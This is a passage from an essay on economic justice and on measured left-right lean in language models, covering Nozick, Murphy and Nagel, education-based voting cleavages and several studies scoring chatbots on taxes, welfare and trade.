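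In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick argued that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received from others by free exchange or gift. If every step was just, the outcome is just, however unequal. He compared a tax on earnings to forced labour, because it makes people work some hours for purposes they have not chosen. He accepted a minimal state that protects people from violence, theft and fraud and enforces contracts, but he thought a state that did more would violate their rights.

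Liam Murphy and Thomas Nagel, in *The Myth of Ownership* (2002), reject his starting point. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people earn before tax depends on a market.
2. The market depends on laws of property, contract and incorporation, and on courts and a currency.
3. A government has to raise taxes to provide these.
4. Pre-tax income is therefore not what people would have had if the government had left them alone, and it cannot serve as a neutral baseline for judging taxes.

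Murphy and Nagel think property and taxation have to be justified together, as one system. Suppose a doctor earns $300,000 before tax and pays $90,000 of it in tax. Nozick's followers see the government taking $90,000 that belongs to her. Murphy and Nagel would say that the $300,000 already reflects many legal choices, including medical licensing, which limits how many people can compete with her. The free-market economist Milton Friedman examined medical licensing in his doctoral dissertation.

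Lindsey came to a similar position in his 2020 essay, where he rejects the idea that economic freedom exists before the state. 200-Proof Liberals (2020) quotes him as saying that free markets "as we know them today are impossible without the modern state".

A libertarian can answer that needing the state to protect something is different from owing that thing to the state. People's safety from assault also depends on tax-funded police and courts, but people don't conclude that the government may decide how much bodily safety each person deserves. Licensing doesn't defeat the libertarian argument either, because libertarians would abolish it and let the doctor keep whatever she earned afterwards.

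The comparison with assault works less well for much of modern property. A body has boundaries without any law, but a legislature has to decide what a patent covers and how long it lasts. But Murphy and Nagel's argument doesn't settle how much to redistribute. A legislature could accept every step of it and still choose low taxes because it expected growth to help the poor more than transfers would.

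People who agree that gratuitous coercion is wrong can still disagree about whether redistribution is gratuitous, because they disagree about whether it is justified. Enforcing property rights also involves coercion, as when the police remove a homeless person from someone else's empty building. Libertarians can say that lower taxes reduce coercion, and egalitarians can say that a guaranteed income does, because fewer people have to accept whatever terms an employer offers. Both can also appeal to moral equality, since libertarians can argue that people have equal rights over what they earn, and egalitarians that people have an equal claim to the conditions of a decent life.

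### The claim that history has moved towards markets

Before he gave up on small government, Lindsey argued that history had been moving in a libertarian direction. In 2007 his critics pointed out that American politicians were winning elections with economic populism and social conservatism. He replied in Cato Unbound's *Cyclical versus Secular Change* that they were describing a short-term swing, while he was asking about the long-run trend. He conceded that his opponents had the momentum on economic questions at the time, but attributed this partly to the business cycle.

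Across many such cycles, he saw two lasting changes. American conservatives had become more liberal about race, sex, the role of women and censorship. American liberals, meaning people on the left, had come to appreciate market competition and to see the limits of government policy much more clearly than in the 1960s, when Presidents Kennedy and Johnson were expanding federal programmes.

Lindsey attributed both changes to mass affluence. Prosperous societies become more diverse in their values, and their citizens resist having one group's beliefs imposed on everyone. Their economies also come to depend on decentralized, flexible enterprise, so governments that want growth have to adopt market-friendly policies whatever the parties would prefer. Lindsey offered this second mechanism as a reason to expect market liberalization to last, but it doesn't show that liberalization is morally right.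 It would explain the change either way, just as interests might explain redistribution.

The same issue of the magazine carried several objections. The journalist Matthew Yglesias welcomed the relaxation of social norms but saw nothing libertarian in it, because it had relied on intrusive laws against discrimination. He agreed that parts of the economy had become less regulated but denied that this was an ideological victory. He also expected the federal commitment to health and retirement security to stay. Julian Sanchez, of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, thought that Lindsey had confused having more options, which wealth provides, with having fewer restraints. Sanchez argued that showing Americans were becoming more libertarian would require evidence that an increasingly libertarian idea of justice was driving at least some of the changes, and the polls Lindsey cited did not persuade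 him. The conservative writer Jonah Goldberg accused Lindsey of writing his own priorities into history.

Lindsey's later work supports some of these objections. By 2020 he was calling principled hostility to the state "wildly unpopular" as a practical programme. He also reported that the United States ranked second among rich countries in social spending as a share of national income, if one counts tax-favoured private spending and allows for taxes on benefits. The Niskanen Center, the think tank he later joined, calls him a "recovering libertarian" who wants robust social insurance and capable government to complement free markets.

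Respect for competition and demand for social insurance can grow together. If both have grown, opinion may have moved right on price controls and state ownership and left on health care and pensions. A model that favoured both competition and social insurance would then match the trend on each, although a single economic score might place it near the centre.

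## The case that the skew reflects class and party

Some social groups supply more of the text and ratings that shape a model than others do, and the third reading is that the model answers as those groups would. This explanation does not depend on a long-run trend in economic opinion. Commentators often call these groups "the elite" or "the educated", but high earners, highly educated people and supporters of left parties overlap only partly, and they disagree about taxes. The third reading therefore predicts very little until someone specifies which group the models are supposed to resemble.

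### How educated voters and high earners parted company

In the 1950s and 1960s, voting in Western democracies mostly followed class. People with little money and schooling tended to vote for the left, and people with more of either tended to vote for the right. In *Brahmin Left versus Merchant Right*, Gethin, Martínez-Toledano and Piketty (2021) traced the decline of this pattern. They assembled nearly every election survey conducted in 21 democracies: 17 in Western Europe, plus the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The surveys cover more than 300 elections between 1948 and 2020, and typically had between 2,000 and 4,000 respondents each.

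Their left group contains social democratic, socialist, communist and green parties. The right group contains conservative, Christian democratic and anti-immigration parties, along with most liberal ones. For each period they calculated a simple difference:

*education gap* = left vote among the most educated 10% − left vote among the other 90%

They did the same for the 10% with the highest incomes. Using the top tenth by education keeps the group the same size even though far more people now go to university. In the early decades, this group included many people who had only finished secondary school, while by the 2010s a larger share had master's degrees or doctorates.

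In the twelve countries with data going back to the 1960s, the education gap was about −15 percentage points in that decade, after allowing for income, age, religion and other characteristics. It then rose by roughly five points a decade, reaching zero in the 1990s and +10 in 2016–2020. The income gap, after allowing for education, only narrowed from −15 to about −10. High earners stayed with the right while the most educated voters moved to the left. Gethin and his co-authors call the two sides the "Brahmin left", after the priests and intellectuals of India's caste system, and the "merchant right".

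The shift began in the 1950s, before most green and anti-immigration parties existed, and the rise of the greens accounts for only about 15% of it. Changes in who is highly educated, such as the growing number of women, also account for about 15%.

The pattern has exceptions. Portugal and Ireland show no clear reversal on education. In the United States the income gap may be disappearing, since in 2016 and 2020 the top tenth of earners were no longer significantly less likely than other voters to choose the Democrats. The World Inequality Lab's *Political Cleavages*, a chapter of the World Inequality Report 2026, finds that high-income Americans have become more likely than low-income ones to vote Democratic. But Darcillon (2022), in *The Brahmin Left, the Merchant Right, and the Bloc Bourgeois*, says that higher-income households favoured Donald Trump in 2020, so the answer probably depends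 on how one measures income and where one draws the line. The reversal is much less common outside the West. In the 34 non-Western democracies that *Political Cleavages* examines, high-income and highly educated voters usually still favour the same parties.

A person's vote is weak evidence of their views on tax, because parties take positions on many other subjects. To see which subjects mattered, Gethin and colleagues matched their surveys with a database of party manifestos, in which researchers have classified each statement by topic. Parties with more pro-market manifestos attract high earners about as strongly as they did in the 1960s. But the correlation between how socially progressive a party's manifesto was and how educated its voters were rose from none in the 1960s to 0.46 by the 2010s. So education came to divide voters mainly on subjects such as immigration, the environment,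 and law and order.

Left parties kept their economic programmes. Relative to the average party, social democrats put about as much emphasis on redistribution in the 2010s as they did after the war, and green parties take similar economic positions. A graduate who votes green because of climate change therefore also votes for a left-wing economic programme, whether or not she has thought about it.

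### How parties tie separate issues together

A person's view of abortion doesn't logically determine their view of who should own the railways. But people who follow Western politics can often guess one from the other, so they may assume the two go together everywhere.

Cultural and economic conservatism don't usually go together worldwide. Between 1989 and 2014, the World Values Survey interviewed about 326,000 people in 99 countries about three cultural subjects (sexual morality, immigration and women's place in the workforce) and two economic ones (welfare and inequality, and private or state ownership of business). For all six pairings of a cultural attitude with an economic one, the average correlation within countries was small and negative, which means that cultural conservatives were slightly more likely to be on the economic left. In the usual Western pattern they are on the economic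 right, which would make the correlation positive. Depending on the pair, only 7% to 21% of countries had a statistically significant positive correlation, while 34% to 58% had a significant negative one.

In formerly communist countries the package is mostly reversed. Every pair had significant negative correlations in at least half of these countries, and one pair had them in 84%. Results elsewhere were more mixed, though negative correlations still outnumbered positive ones for most pairs. The usual package appeared weakly among people with a strong interest in politics in developed or socially liberal countries.

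These correlations are small, and some of them disappear after controlling for age, sex, education and income. The data are stronger evidence that the Western package isn't universal than that the opposite package is universal. *How different are cultural and economic ideology?* (2020), a review of the research, describes the two dimensions as distinct but often moderately correlated, and says the strength and direction of the correlation vary between people and countries.

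One explanation for that variation is party competition. To win elections, a party has to unite groups that want different things, such as trade unions that want higher wages and secular professionals who want legal abortion. Politicians and journalists then call all these demands "left-wing". People who follow politics learn their side's positions and adopt the ones they had no view on, while people who pay little attention don't learn them and keep a mixture of views. In American surveys from the 1950s, a person's position on one issue was usually a poor guide to their position on another. The views of Americans who follow politics closely now line up much more consistently.

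Malka and Soto (2015) describe how this pressure can work against a person's inclinations. A strong need for security and certainty draws people to cultural conservatism, but its effect on their economic views depends on which of two influences is stronger. Someone who dislikes risk has a reason to want unemployment insurance, but if she also thinks of herself as a conservative and keeps hearing that conservatives oppose welfare, she has a reason to reject it.

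The package can be common in political debate and absent from the public as a whole. Suppose that a fifth of the population follows politics closely, and that among them the correlation between cultural and economic views is +0.4, while among everyone else it is −0.1. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the correlation for the whole population is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.1) = 0

These numbers are invented, but they show why surveys and newspapers can give such different impressions. The survey counts everyone equally, while the attentive fifth probably produces most political writing.

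### High earners, the highly educated and educated left voters

*High earners* supported redistribution less than people with lower incomes did, at every level of education. Darcillon and Bruno Amable found this in surveys from a large number of rich countries between 1985 and 2018. Wealth may matter more than income. In France, the only country where Gethin and his co-authors had good data on wealth, it had a much larger effect than income on whether people voted for the left.

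Opinion surveys suggest that more educated people tend to be further right on economics, although they are often assumed to be on the left because so many of them vote for left parties. *Inclusion without Solidarity* (2020) uses the European Social Survey to argue that going to university encourages progressive ideas about cultural inclusion but makes people less supportive of redistribution, and that graduates' comfortable circumstances explain only part of this. In the World Values Survey rounds of 2005–07 and 2010–14, more education also went with more liberal cultural views and more right-wing economic ones, even among people with similar incomes.

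Support depends on the kind of spending, though. Amable and Darcillon (2022), in *Brahmin left versus merchant right*, found that people treat unemployment benefits as pure redistribution, so support for them follows the same pattern as support for redistribution in general. But people sometimes see education spending as an investment, and those with high incomes and many years of education may favour it.

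*Educated supporters of left parties* are only some of the highly educated. By 2016–2020 the left parties were winning almost half the vote among the most educated tenth, up from about a quarter in the 1950s. Highly educated people as a whole can therefore be less supportive of redistribution than the public, even though those who vote left are more supportive. In an invented example, 68% of the public favours redistribution, along with 80% of educated left voters and 46% of other educated people. If the two educated groups are equally large, 63% of educated people favour it, five points fewer than the public.

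The World Inequality Lab says left parties increasingly attract teachers, health workers, public employees and educated city dwellers, who care about climate change, minority rights and gender equality as well as redistribution. Many teachers and nurses have degrees but fairly modest incomes, so they have less to lose from higher taxes than a corporate lawyer does. Some also work in services that taxes pay for.

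Even so, a left party's manifesto is not a reliable guide to its educated voters' opinions. In a later paper also titled *Brahmin left versus merchant right*, Amable and Darcillon (2025) compared support for parties with support for particular policies in 11 rich countries from 1985 to 2020, and found only a weak association. They also found that the split between a Brahmin left and a merchant right had not appeared everywhere. In his 2022 summary, Darcillon suggested that some left voters may have become less concerned about inequality, and that better-off members of the educated left might join educated members of the affluent right in a single "bloc bourgeois", of the kind that elected Emmanuel Macron in France. The evidence that educated left voters are to the left of the public on economics is therefore weaker than the evidence about high earners.

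Views on regulation are harder to establish for all three groups. In the World Values Survey, people with higher incomes and people with more education tend to prefer private over state ownership of business, but this doesn't show what they think about regulation. A person can want electricity companies to be privately owned and also want strict limits on their emissions.

In the same survey, people with lower incomes and people with less education were both more favourable to economic protection and more conservative on cultural questions. Their views are typically close to those of a churchgoing trade unionist who wants higher taxes on the rich and a stricter abortion law.

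### What a model would look like if it mirrored each group

The table turns these findings into predictions about skew, the gap between the model and the public.

| If the model mirrors | Social questions | Economic questions |
|---|---|---|
| High earners | Left of the public | Right of the public, so near the centre of the scale or right of it |
| Highly educated people as a whole | Clearly left of the public | Somewhat right of the public on redistribution, but favourable to education spending |
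| Educated supporters of left parties | Clearly left of the public | Left of the public |
| Lower-income voters | More conservative than the public | Left of the public, especially on benefits |

Europeans as a whole lean left on the statement about income differences, so a model that answered like a well-paid European could still score in the left half of the scale. That would look like a left-wing bias on the Political Compass Test, even though the model would be more right-wing than most of the people it was answering.

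The first two rows make it hard to explain a left-wing economic skew by class alone. If models had simply absorbed the views of people with money and degrees, they should favor redistribution less than the public does. For the class-and-party reading to explain a skew to the left, party has to account for most of it. The models would have to resemble the educated people who support left parties, or the political writing in which left-wing economics and progressive social views appear together.

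A skew to the left on both kinds of question wouldn't settle the matter either, because the moral-progress reading also predicts it. More specific questions might separate the two readings. The argument from social rights supports help for the unemployed much more strongly than subsidies for university students, many of whom will earn more than the average taxpayer. If a model were far to the left of the public on university funding but close to it on unemployment benefit, its views would resemble a graduate's more than a moral reformer's.

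Another test is to compare countries. In a formerly communist country, cultural conservatism and left-wing economics often go together. If a model answering in that country's language gave the standard Western combination instead, its answers would probably owe more to Western political debate than to local opinion. The moral-progress reading makes no prediction about local opinion, since a moral truth should be the same in every language.

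Whoever runs these tests should decide beforehand which group's views they expect the models to reflect. Otherwise the explanation fits any result, because they can attribute a skew to the right to high earners, a skew to the left to educated progressives, and a mixture to both.

### Whether it matters who holds a view

The main objection to the class-and-party reading is that it encourages the genetic fallacy, the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. Most doctors are well-paid graduates, and most of them believe that smoking causes cancer, but their class is no reason to doubt that it does. Similarly, even if every model's answers on tax exactly matched those of educated left voters, the answers could still be correct.

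The objection is sound, so this reading can't refute either left-wing or right-wing economics. At most, it can explain why people hold either view by pointing to causes unrelated to whether the view is true.

Some voters take their economic views from their party. If a voter supports rent control only because her party does, she would have opposed it had the party opposed it, so her agreement is almost no evidence about the merits of rent control. A million voters like her add no more evidence than the party's original decision did. Doctors also mostly take the link between smoking and cancer on trust, but their belief traces back to researchers who compared smokers with non-smokers. A party's economic policy may likewise begin with careful research, or it may begin with a need to keep unions and professionals in one coalition. Anyone who wants to treat educated agreement as evidence for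 a policy has to find out why the party adopted it.

People generally call the models' answers on slavery and votes for women progressive, but that shared label is a weak reason to give progressive views on taxation some of the same confidence. The inference would be reasonable if the issues expressed a single outlook, so that people who understood one tended to understand the others. But in most of the world, liberal views about sex and women's work do not reliably go with left-wing economic ones. When the same parties offer both as a package, their appearing together is poor evidence that they share a justification. This also affects Huemer's inference from the way liberal changes fit together, because a coalition can make issues look connected by combining them for electoral reasons.

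Defenders of the moral-progress reading can reply that people who think hard about politics in free, prosperous countries may have noticed a real connection between equal status and material security, the one Marshall described, even if other people have missed it. But then we would expect education to move people to the left on economics, and in the survey data it tends to move them to the right. Defenders would have to explain why educated people who vote for left parties see the connection when other educated people don't.

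If this reading is right, someone who asks a chatbot what ordinary people want from government may get the opinions of educated left voters. That would give them a false picture of the public, even if those opinions are wise. Suppose the churchgoing trade unionist and the owner of the software firm both question such a model. Its answers would match the trade unionist's views on taxes and the owner's views on abortion. Neither could tell from those answers that a third person, who agrees with the model on both issues, had a much larger part in shaping it.

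## What language models answer on taxes, welfare and regulation

The predictions about class and party concern a model's skew against a real public, but most studies measure only its lean. On economic questions the lean is usually to the left, though its size varies widely with the method, and on trade the models tend to favour the market. The results below are for models released up to 2025, and no economic results appear to have been published yet for models released since the middle of 2026.

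### How the Political Compass Test scores economic answers

The makers of the Political Compass Test keep its scoring rule secret. To reconstruct it in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) submitted 372 random sets of answers to the test's website and recorded the scores. They found that 18 of the 62 statements affect the economic score, one more than Gurgurov and colleagues had counted. Each reply is worth a fixed number of points, and the score is the sum. Moving from one extreme reply to the other on an economic statement changes the score by 1.11 points on average, so the 18 statements cover the 20 points between −10 and +10.

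One statement on the test is that a genuine free market requires restrictions on the ability of multinationals to create monopolies. It addresses regulation fairly directly, but a model's answer to it affects neither the economic nor the social score.

Some respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, a known weakness of agree-or-disagree questions that *Framing the Narrative* (2026) also raises for language models. This tendency can't produce a lean on the economic axis, because agreement counts as left-wing on nine of the economic statements and right-wing on the other nine. A model that chose "strongly disagree" every time would score 0.0 on economics. The social axis isn't balanced this way, and the same model would score +4.36 there, well towards the authoritarian end.

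The economic score is noisy because it depends on a few heavily weighted statements. Random answers would average a score of zero, but any one attempt would typically land about two points above or below that. A score of −1.5 from a single run is therefore weak evidence of a lean. A score near zero doesn't reliably indicate moderate views either, because a model too small to understand the statements will also score about zero. Debevc and colleagues found that the smallest version of Google's Gemma 3 gave left-wing answers exactly as often as chance would predict.

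They add that the test has been online since 2001, apparently with little revision, so its midpoint may not match the average position of any public today.

### Scores on the economic axis

The widest set of economic scores comes from *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025), a study of "Overton windows", the ranges of political views that societies, or here models, treat as acceptable to express. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi asked each model to write a short essay on each of the 62 statements instead of picking a reply. Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then rated how far each essay agreed with the statement. On a sample of 248 essays, its ratings matched human judgements of agreement or disagreement about 90% of the time.

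The table gives the economic scores of some of the 27 models, roughly in order of release for each developer.

| Developer | Economic score (−10 left, +10 right) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo −3.0; GPT-4 −0.6; GPT-4 Turbo −0.7; GPT-4o −0.4; GPT-5-mini −6.2 |
| Google | Gemini 1.0 Pro −6.6; Gemini 1.5 Pro −1.9; Gemini 2.0 Flash −5.1 |
| Meta | Llama 2 −2.0; Llama 3 −4.6; Llama 4 −6.4 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku −6.9 |
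| Alibaba | Qwen 32B −3.2; Qwen 3 −3.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V2 −0.7; DeepSeek-R1 −1.4 |
| Cohere | Command +1.4; Command R −4.3 |

Of the 27 models, 24 scored to the left of zero, and Cohere's Command was the furthest right. The median score was −2.0, which is a modest lean on a scale of this width. Twelve models were within 1.5 points of zero, the band that Azzopardi and Moshfeghi call the centre. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.4, but its economic and social scores are both identical to those of the older Claude 2.1, which may be a copying error.)

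Azzopardi and Moshfeghi observe that newer models tend to be further left. Meta's scores fit this pattern well. OpenAI's stayed close to zero through three versions and then jumped by almost six points with GPT-5-mini, while Google's moved towards the centre and back. Only about five of the 18 economic answers would need to switch from one extreme to the other to produce OpenAI's jump. GPT-5-mini also ran with a setting that makes answers more random, because it does not accept the one used for the other models.

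Most earlier studies required a model to choose one of the test's four replies. By 2024, Röttger and colleagues, among others, had criticized this practice because scores were so sensitive to the wording and format of the prompt. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wright and colleagues found in 2024 that multiple-choice and open-ended answers can place the same model at different positions.

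To deal with the wording problem, Debevc and colleagues gave the test to eight versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 in 300 combinations of language, instructions, order of replies and other details, then averaged the scores. The larger models still leaned left. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had an average economic score of −2.7, about half the −5.7 that Azzopardi and Moshfeghi report for a Gemma 3 model, possibly of a different size. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, but *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the official translations may not be equivalent.

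Debevc and colleagues found no sign that letting models answer freely shrinks their leftward lean, as it should if the multiple-choice format were creating it. When models wrote an answer in English before choosing a reply, their economic scores moved 0.65 of a point further left on average. When Qwen 3 also reasoned at length first, the difference was 1.9 points. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly across the two formats, and the 0.65-point shift could easily be due to chance.

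The models' answers varied more than a single score shows. In the largest version of Gemma 3, the most probable reply was on the left for 71% of the economic statements, or about 13 of the 18. In the largest version of Qwen 3 it was 67%, or about 12, so each model took the right-wing side on five or six statements. Random answers would average nine on each side. When Debevc and colleagues told Gemma 3 to answer as a centrist, its share of "strongly" replies fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of its answers were still on the left.

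In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn and colleagues used their own statements and scoring instead of the Political Compass and found a smaller lean. Different methods can double or halve a model's score, so the direction of the lean is much better established than its size.

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, gave models the Political Compass Test and two other questionnaires, ten times each. Averaged over the three, the chatbots scored left of centre on economics. He then combined the questionnaires with three other measures:

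- how far a model's vocabulary resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress;
- whether its policy recommendations were left-wing, centrist or right-wing;
- how warmly it wrote about politicians, judges and journalists of each side.

All 20 chatbots in Rozado's combined ranking leaned left. Google's small Gemma 1.1 and xAI's Grok Beta leaned least, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro leaned most. But the ranking reflects more than economic views, since praise for a Democratic senator or frequent mention of "gun violence" also moves a model to the left. GPT-4o, for example, was the fourth most left-leaning chatbot in the ranking, yet its economic score in the Overton-window study was only −0.4.

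All these scores come from models that were not told whose views to express. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi found that most models would not argue for positions that were both economically right-wing and socially liberal, even when asked to. But in a study by Debevc and colleagues, a prompt describing a supporter of laissez-faire moved the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from −2.7 to +6.9, and one describing a Marxist moved it to −7.4. Small models can be erratic. When Bernardelle and colleagues added left-libertarian cues to the characters the models were playing, three of the four smallest models moved to the right on economics.

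### Welfare statements and social budgets

Voting advice websites, which match voters with parties, provide questions closer to actual policy. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used 239 statements from such websites in seven European countries. One statement proposes free childcare for all parents at least three days a week, and they count a model's agreement as support for a larger welfare state.

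Each statement appeared in six forms, including a negated version and one with the opposite meaning, so that a model that agreed with everything would not appear to have a consistent view. Each form was tested with 12 instructions, 30 times each, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. The stance score runs from −1 (always against a policy) to +1 (always in favour), and a value near zero means that the model's answers switched between for and against.

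Three openly available models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, mostly favoured an expanded welfare state and opposed "liberal economic policy" ("liberal" in the European sense of market-friendly). Pythia's answers were the least steady, and it had no statistically significant stance on four of the study's eight policy areas. All three models are fairly small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to large commercial chatbots.

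A model can approve of free childcare without having to give up other spending. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026) added a budget constraint in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*. In April 2026 they asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide a fixed sum, $390 billion for Spain and $1.2 trillion for Germany, among 12 areas of social spending. Each model did this six times for each country.

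On average, the models allocated 15.3% of the budget to pensions and older people in Spain and 14.1% in Germany. The researchers' reference figure, based on actual European spending, is 40% to 45%. Claude came closest, with 25.6% in Spain, and GPT-4o was furthest away, with about 8% in both countries. The models allocated roughly four times the usual share to housing and twice the usual share to employment. In Spain, their average would provide about $60 billion for pensions and older people, compared with at least $156 billion under the reference shares.

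Because the total was fixed, these budgets show the models' priorities within it, not support for a larger welfare state. Even those priorities are uncertain, because the models had to fund education, which the researchers' reference shares for pensions, health and other benefits leave out. This difference can't explain the whole gap, since pensions would still have a reference share of 32% to 36% if education took a fifth of the money.

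A simpler explanation is that the models spread money over the list they were given. An equal division among 12 areas gives each one 8.3%, almost the same as GPT-4o's share for pensions. Housing normally gets 1% to 3%, so four times that is also close to an equal share. The prompts also described youth unemployment and a housing crisis in Spain, and housing shortages in Germany, which gave the models a reason to spend more on housing and jobs. They mentioned ageing populations too, but this had less effect. Someone who knew the size of a country's pension commitments would probably not divide the money this way, whatever their politics.

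### Which economic outcomes count most

Chupilkin (2025), in *Left Leaning Models*, studied priorities with a conjoint experiment. In such an experiment, respondents judge many descriptions that differ in several features at once, and the researcher calculates how much each feature affects the judgement. He asked GPT-4o mini to act as a minister or central banker and rate a proposal from 0 ("definitely reject") to 100 ("definitely adopt").

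The five proposals were a fiscal stimulus, an interest-rate decision, a package to lower trade barriers, a tax reform and a regulatory reform. Each came with forecasts for seven outcomes, and each forecast had a high and a low version. This gave 2⁷ = 128 combinations per proposal, or 640 scenarios in total. Chupilkin ran each scenario 100 times, which produced 64,000 answers.

The high forecast for each outcome appeared equally often with every combination of the other forecasts, so an outcome's effect is the average rating with its high forecast minus the average rating with its low one. The average was 69 with low unemployment and 53 with high unemployment, a difference of about 16 points.

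| Outcome | High version | Low version | Effect of the high version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | Higher unemployment | Near 5% | −15.9 |
| Environmental harm | Emissions and pollution increase | They decrease | −14.5 |
| Inequality | Gini coefficient rises by 2 points | It falls by 2 points | −14.3 |
| Financial instability | Bank stress becomes more likely | The system remains stable | −12.7 |
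| Public debt | 90% of national income | Below 60% | −9.0 |
| Inflation | 5% | Near 2% | −7.1 |
| Growth | 2 percentage points above forecast | 0.5 points above forecast | +2.9 |

The Gini coefficient measures income inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 100, where one person has all of it. Chupilkin concludes that the model gives the most weight to unemployment, inequality, the environment and financial stability, and surprisingly little to growth. He adds that some people may call this left of centre.

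The ranking depends on how far apart he set the forecasts. The two growth forecasts differ by 1.5 percentage points, and each point of growth moves the rating by about 2 points. The two inequality forecasts differ by 4 Gini points, and each Gini point moves the rating by about 3.6. If the growth forecasts had ranged from a slump to a boom, 6 percentage points apart, and the effect had grown in proportion, growth would have moved the rating by about 12 points, almost as much as inequality did. If the inequality forecasts had been only one Gini point apart, inequality would have mattered about as much as growth does in the table.

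The growth forecasts also differ from the others in that both are good news. Growth rises even in the low version, while inequality rises in one version and falls in the other. A model that responded mainly to whether news was good or bad would give growth little weight for that reason alone. The environmental forecasts contain no amounts, so they can't be compared per unit with the growth forecasts.

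Showing that a model gives equality more weight than growth therefore requires an exchange rate between the two, such as how much growth a country should give up to lower its Gini coefficient by one point. The experiment could estimate this rate for GPT-4o mini if it included more levels of each outcome. Judging whether the rate was left-wing would also require people's answers to the same scenarios, because conservatives might well put unemployment first too.

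Chupilkin repeated the fiscal-stimulus scenarios with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a Claude Haiku model and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Unemployment had the largest effect in every model, from −12 points for Haiku to −42 for Sonnet. The effect of high growth ranged from −1 to +6. The pattern is therefore not peculiar to GPT-4o mini, but the problem of scale remains because all the models received the same forecasts.

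The answers also don't show whether a model leans toward higher taxes or stricter rules. The tax proposal "changes income- and corporate-tax rates" but doesn't specify whether they go up or down, and the regulatory proposal doesn't specify a direction either.

### Comparing a model with a real public

The most direct evidence of an economic skew comes from Becchetti and Solferino, who gave ChatGPT questions from the European Social Survey. On the statement about income differences, ChatGPT's answer skewed about 0.4 of a point to the left. This skew is small, but a high earner's answer should be to the right of the public's, so ChatGPT does not resemble a high earner on this statement at least.

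The survey also asks how far various things are the government's responsibility, from 0 to 10. ChatGPT's average answer was 9.5 for health care for the sick, 9.4 for a decent standard of living for the old, 7.9 for child care for working parents and 7.1 for a job for everyone. All four are well above the midpoint of 5, but Europeans may also give high answers to such questions.

In their main calculation, Becchetti and Solferino sorted the survey's respondents into 11 groups by where they placed themselves between left and right. For each question, they then looked for the group whose average answer was statistically indistinguishable from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT placed itself at 4.65 on a scale where 1 is the far left and 6 the centre. The Europeans who matched its answer on inequality were 3.17 points further left, at about 1.5. Those who matched it on the size of government were at about 4.4,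 moderately left of centre and only 0.22 of a point from where ChatGPT placed itself.

The inequality result probably makes ChatGPT look more extreme than it is, because group averages hide the variety within each group. About a third of Europeans strongly agree that government should reduce income differences, which counts as 1 on the five-point scale, and many of them must be in the centre or on the right. Every group also includes people who agree less strongly, so even the far left's average will be above 1, and a centrist who strongly agrees will be further left than any group's average. If the centre averaged 2.1 and the far left 1.7 (invented figures), a model that averaged 1.7 would match the far left but differ from the centre by less than half a point.

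ChatGPT's answers were also less extreme when compared with those of graduates than with those of people without a degree, as one would expect if the model resembled educated people on the left. But the calculation combines economic questions with questions on civil rights and the environment, where ChatGPT's answers were furthest left, so we can't tell from it whether the economic answers follow the same pattern.

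Researchers have also tested models on the World Values Survey. Chupilkin mentions a 2024 test of ChatGPT by Qu and Wang. The comparison by Liu and colleagues pools all subjects, so it doesn't measure economic skew separately. There is therefore very little evidence on how far any model differs from a real public on taxes, welfare or regulation, and most of it concerns one chatbot and one continent.

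### Trade and other exceptions

Most economists think free trade is beneficial, so they side with the economic right in opposing tariffs, which are taxes on imports. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku whether various American policy proposals would benefit society. Each model had to give a reason and then answer yes or no. All four took the free-trade side on a proposal to raise tariffs on most imports.

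The same models more often took the liberal side, in the American sense, on proposals that divide experts. These included a higher minimum wage, universal health care, a government pension for everyone over 65, public housing for homeless people, and social questions such as abortion and immigration.

Chupilkin's experiment gives some support to the trade exception. All five of his proposals came with the same forecasts, so any difference in their average ratings must come from the policy descriptions. The package to lower trade barriers had the highest average, 64.5, compared with 61.1 for the fiscal stimulus and 58.1 for the interest-rate decision. The regulatory reform averaged 63.1, so the preference for free trade was slight.

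Some models' opposition to tariffs also depends on how they are asked. In another part of their study, Fulay and colleagues had the models estimate how each proposal would affect 100 invented voters over time, then vote in those voters' interests. When long-term effects carried most of the weight, Claude Sonnet chose the free-trade side 99% of the time and Claude Haiku 91%. GPT-4o did so 56% of the time and GPT-4o mini 3%, although both had opposed tariffs when asked about society as a whole. GPT-4o mini's answers changed with the phrasing of the proposal, and Fulay and colleagues suspect it isn't capable enough to make such estimates reliably.

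The minimum wage may be another exception. When the models predicted how the invented voters would vote, between 65% and 68% of the predictions matched the model's own answer for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku, compared with only 36% for Claude Sonnet. The simplest explanation is that all four models made similar predictions, but Sonnet's own answer was against raising the minimum wage.

These exceptions suggest that the models may follow economists where economists agree and lean left where they don't. But free trade was the only plainly economic proposal on which Fulay and colleagues assumed expert agreement, and one case can't establish a rule. A better test would use popular policies that most economists reject, several from the left and several from the right. It would also have to separate a model's policy preferences from its errors about economic cause and effect, since a model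 might oppose a tariff only because it predicts that prices will rise. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) examines such errors.

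## Whether economic opinion has moved in one direction

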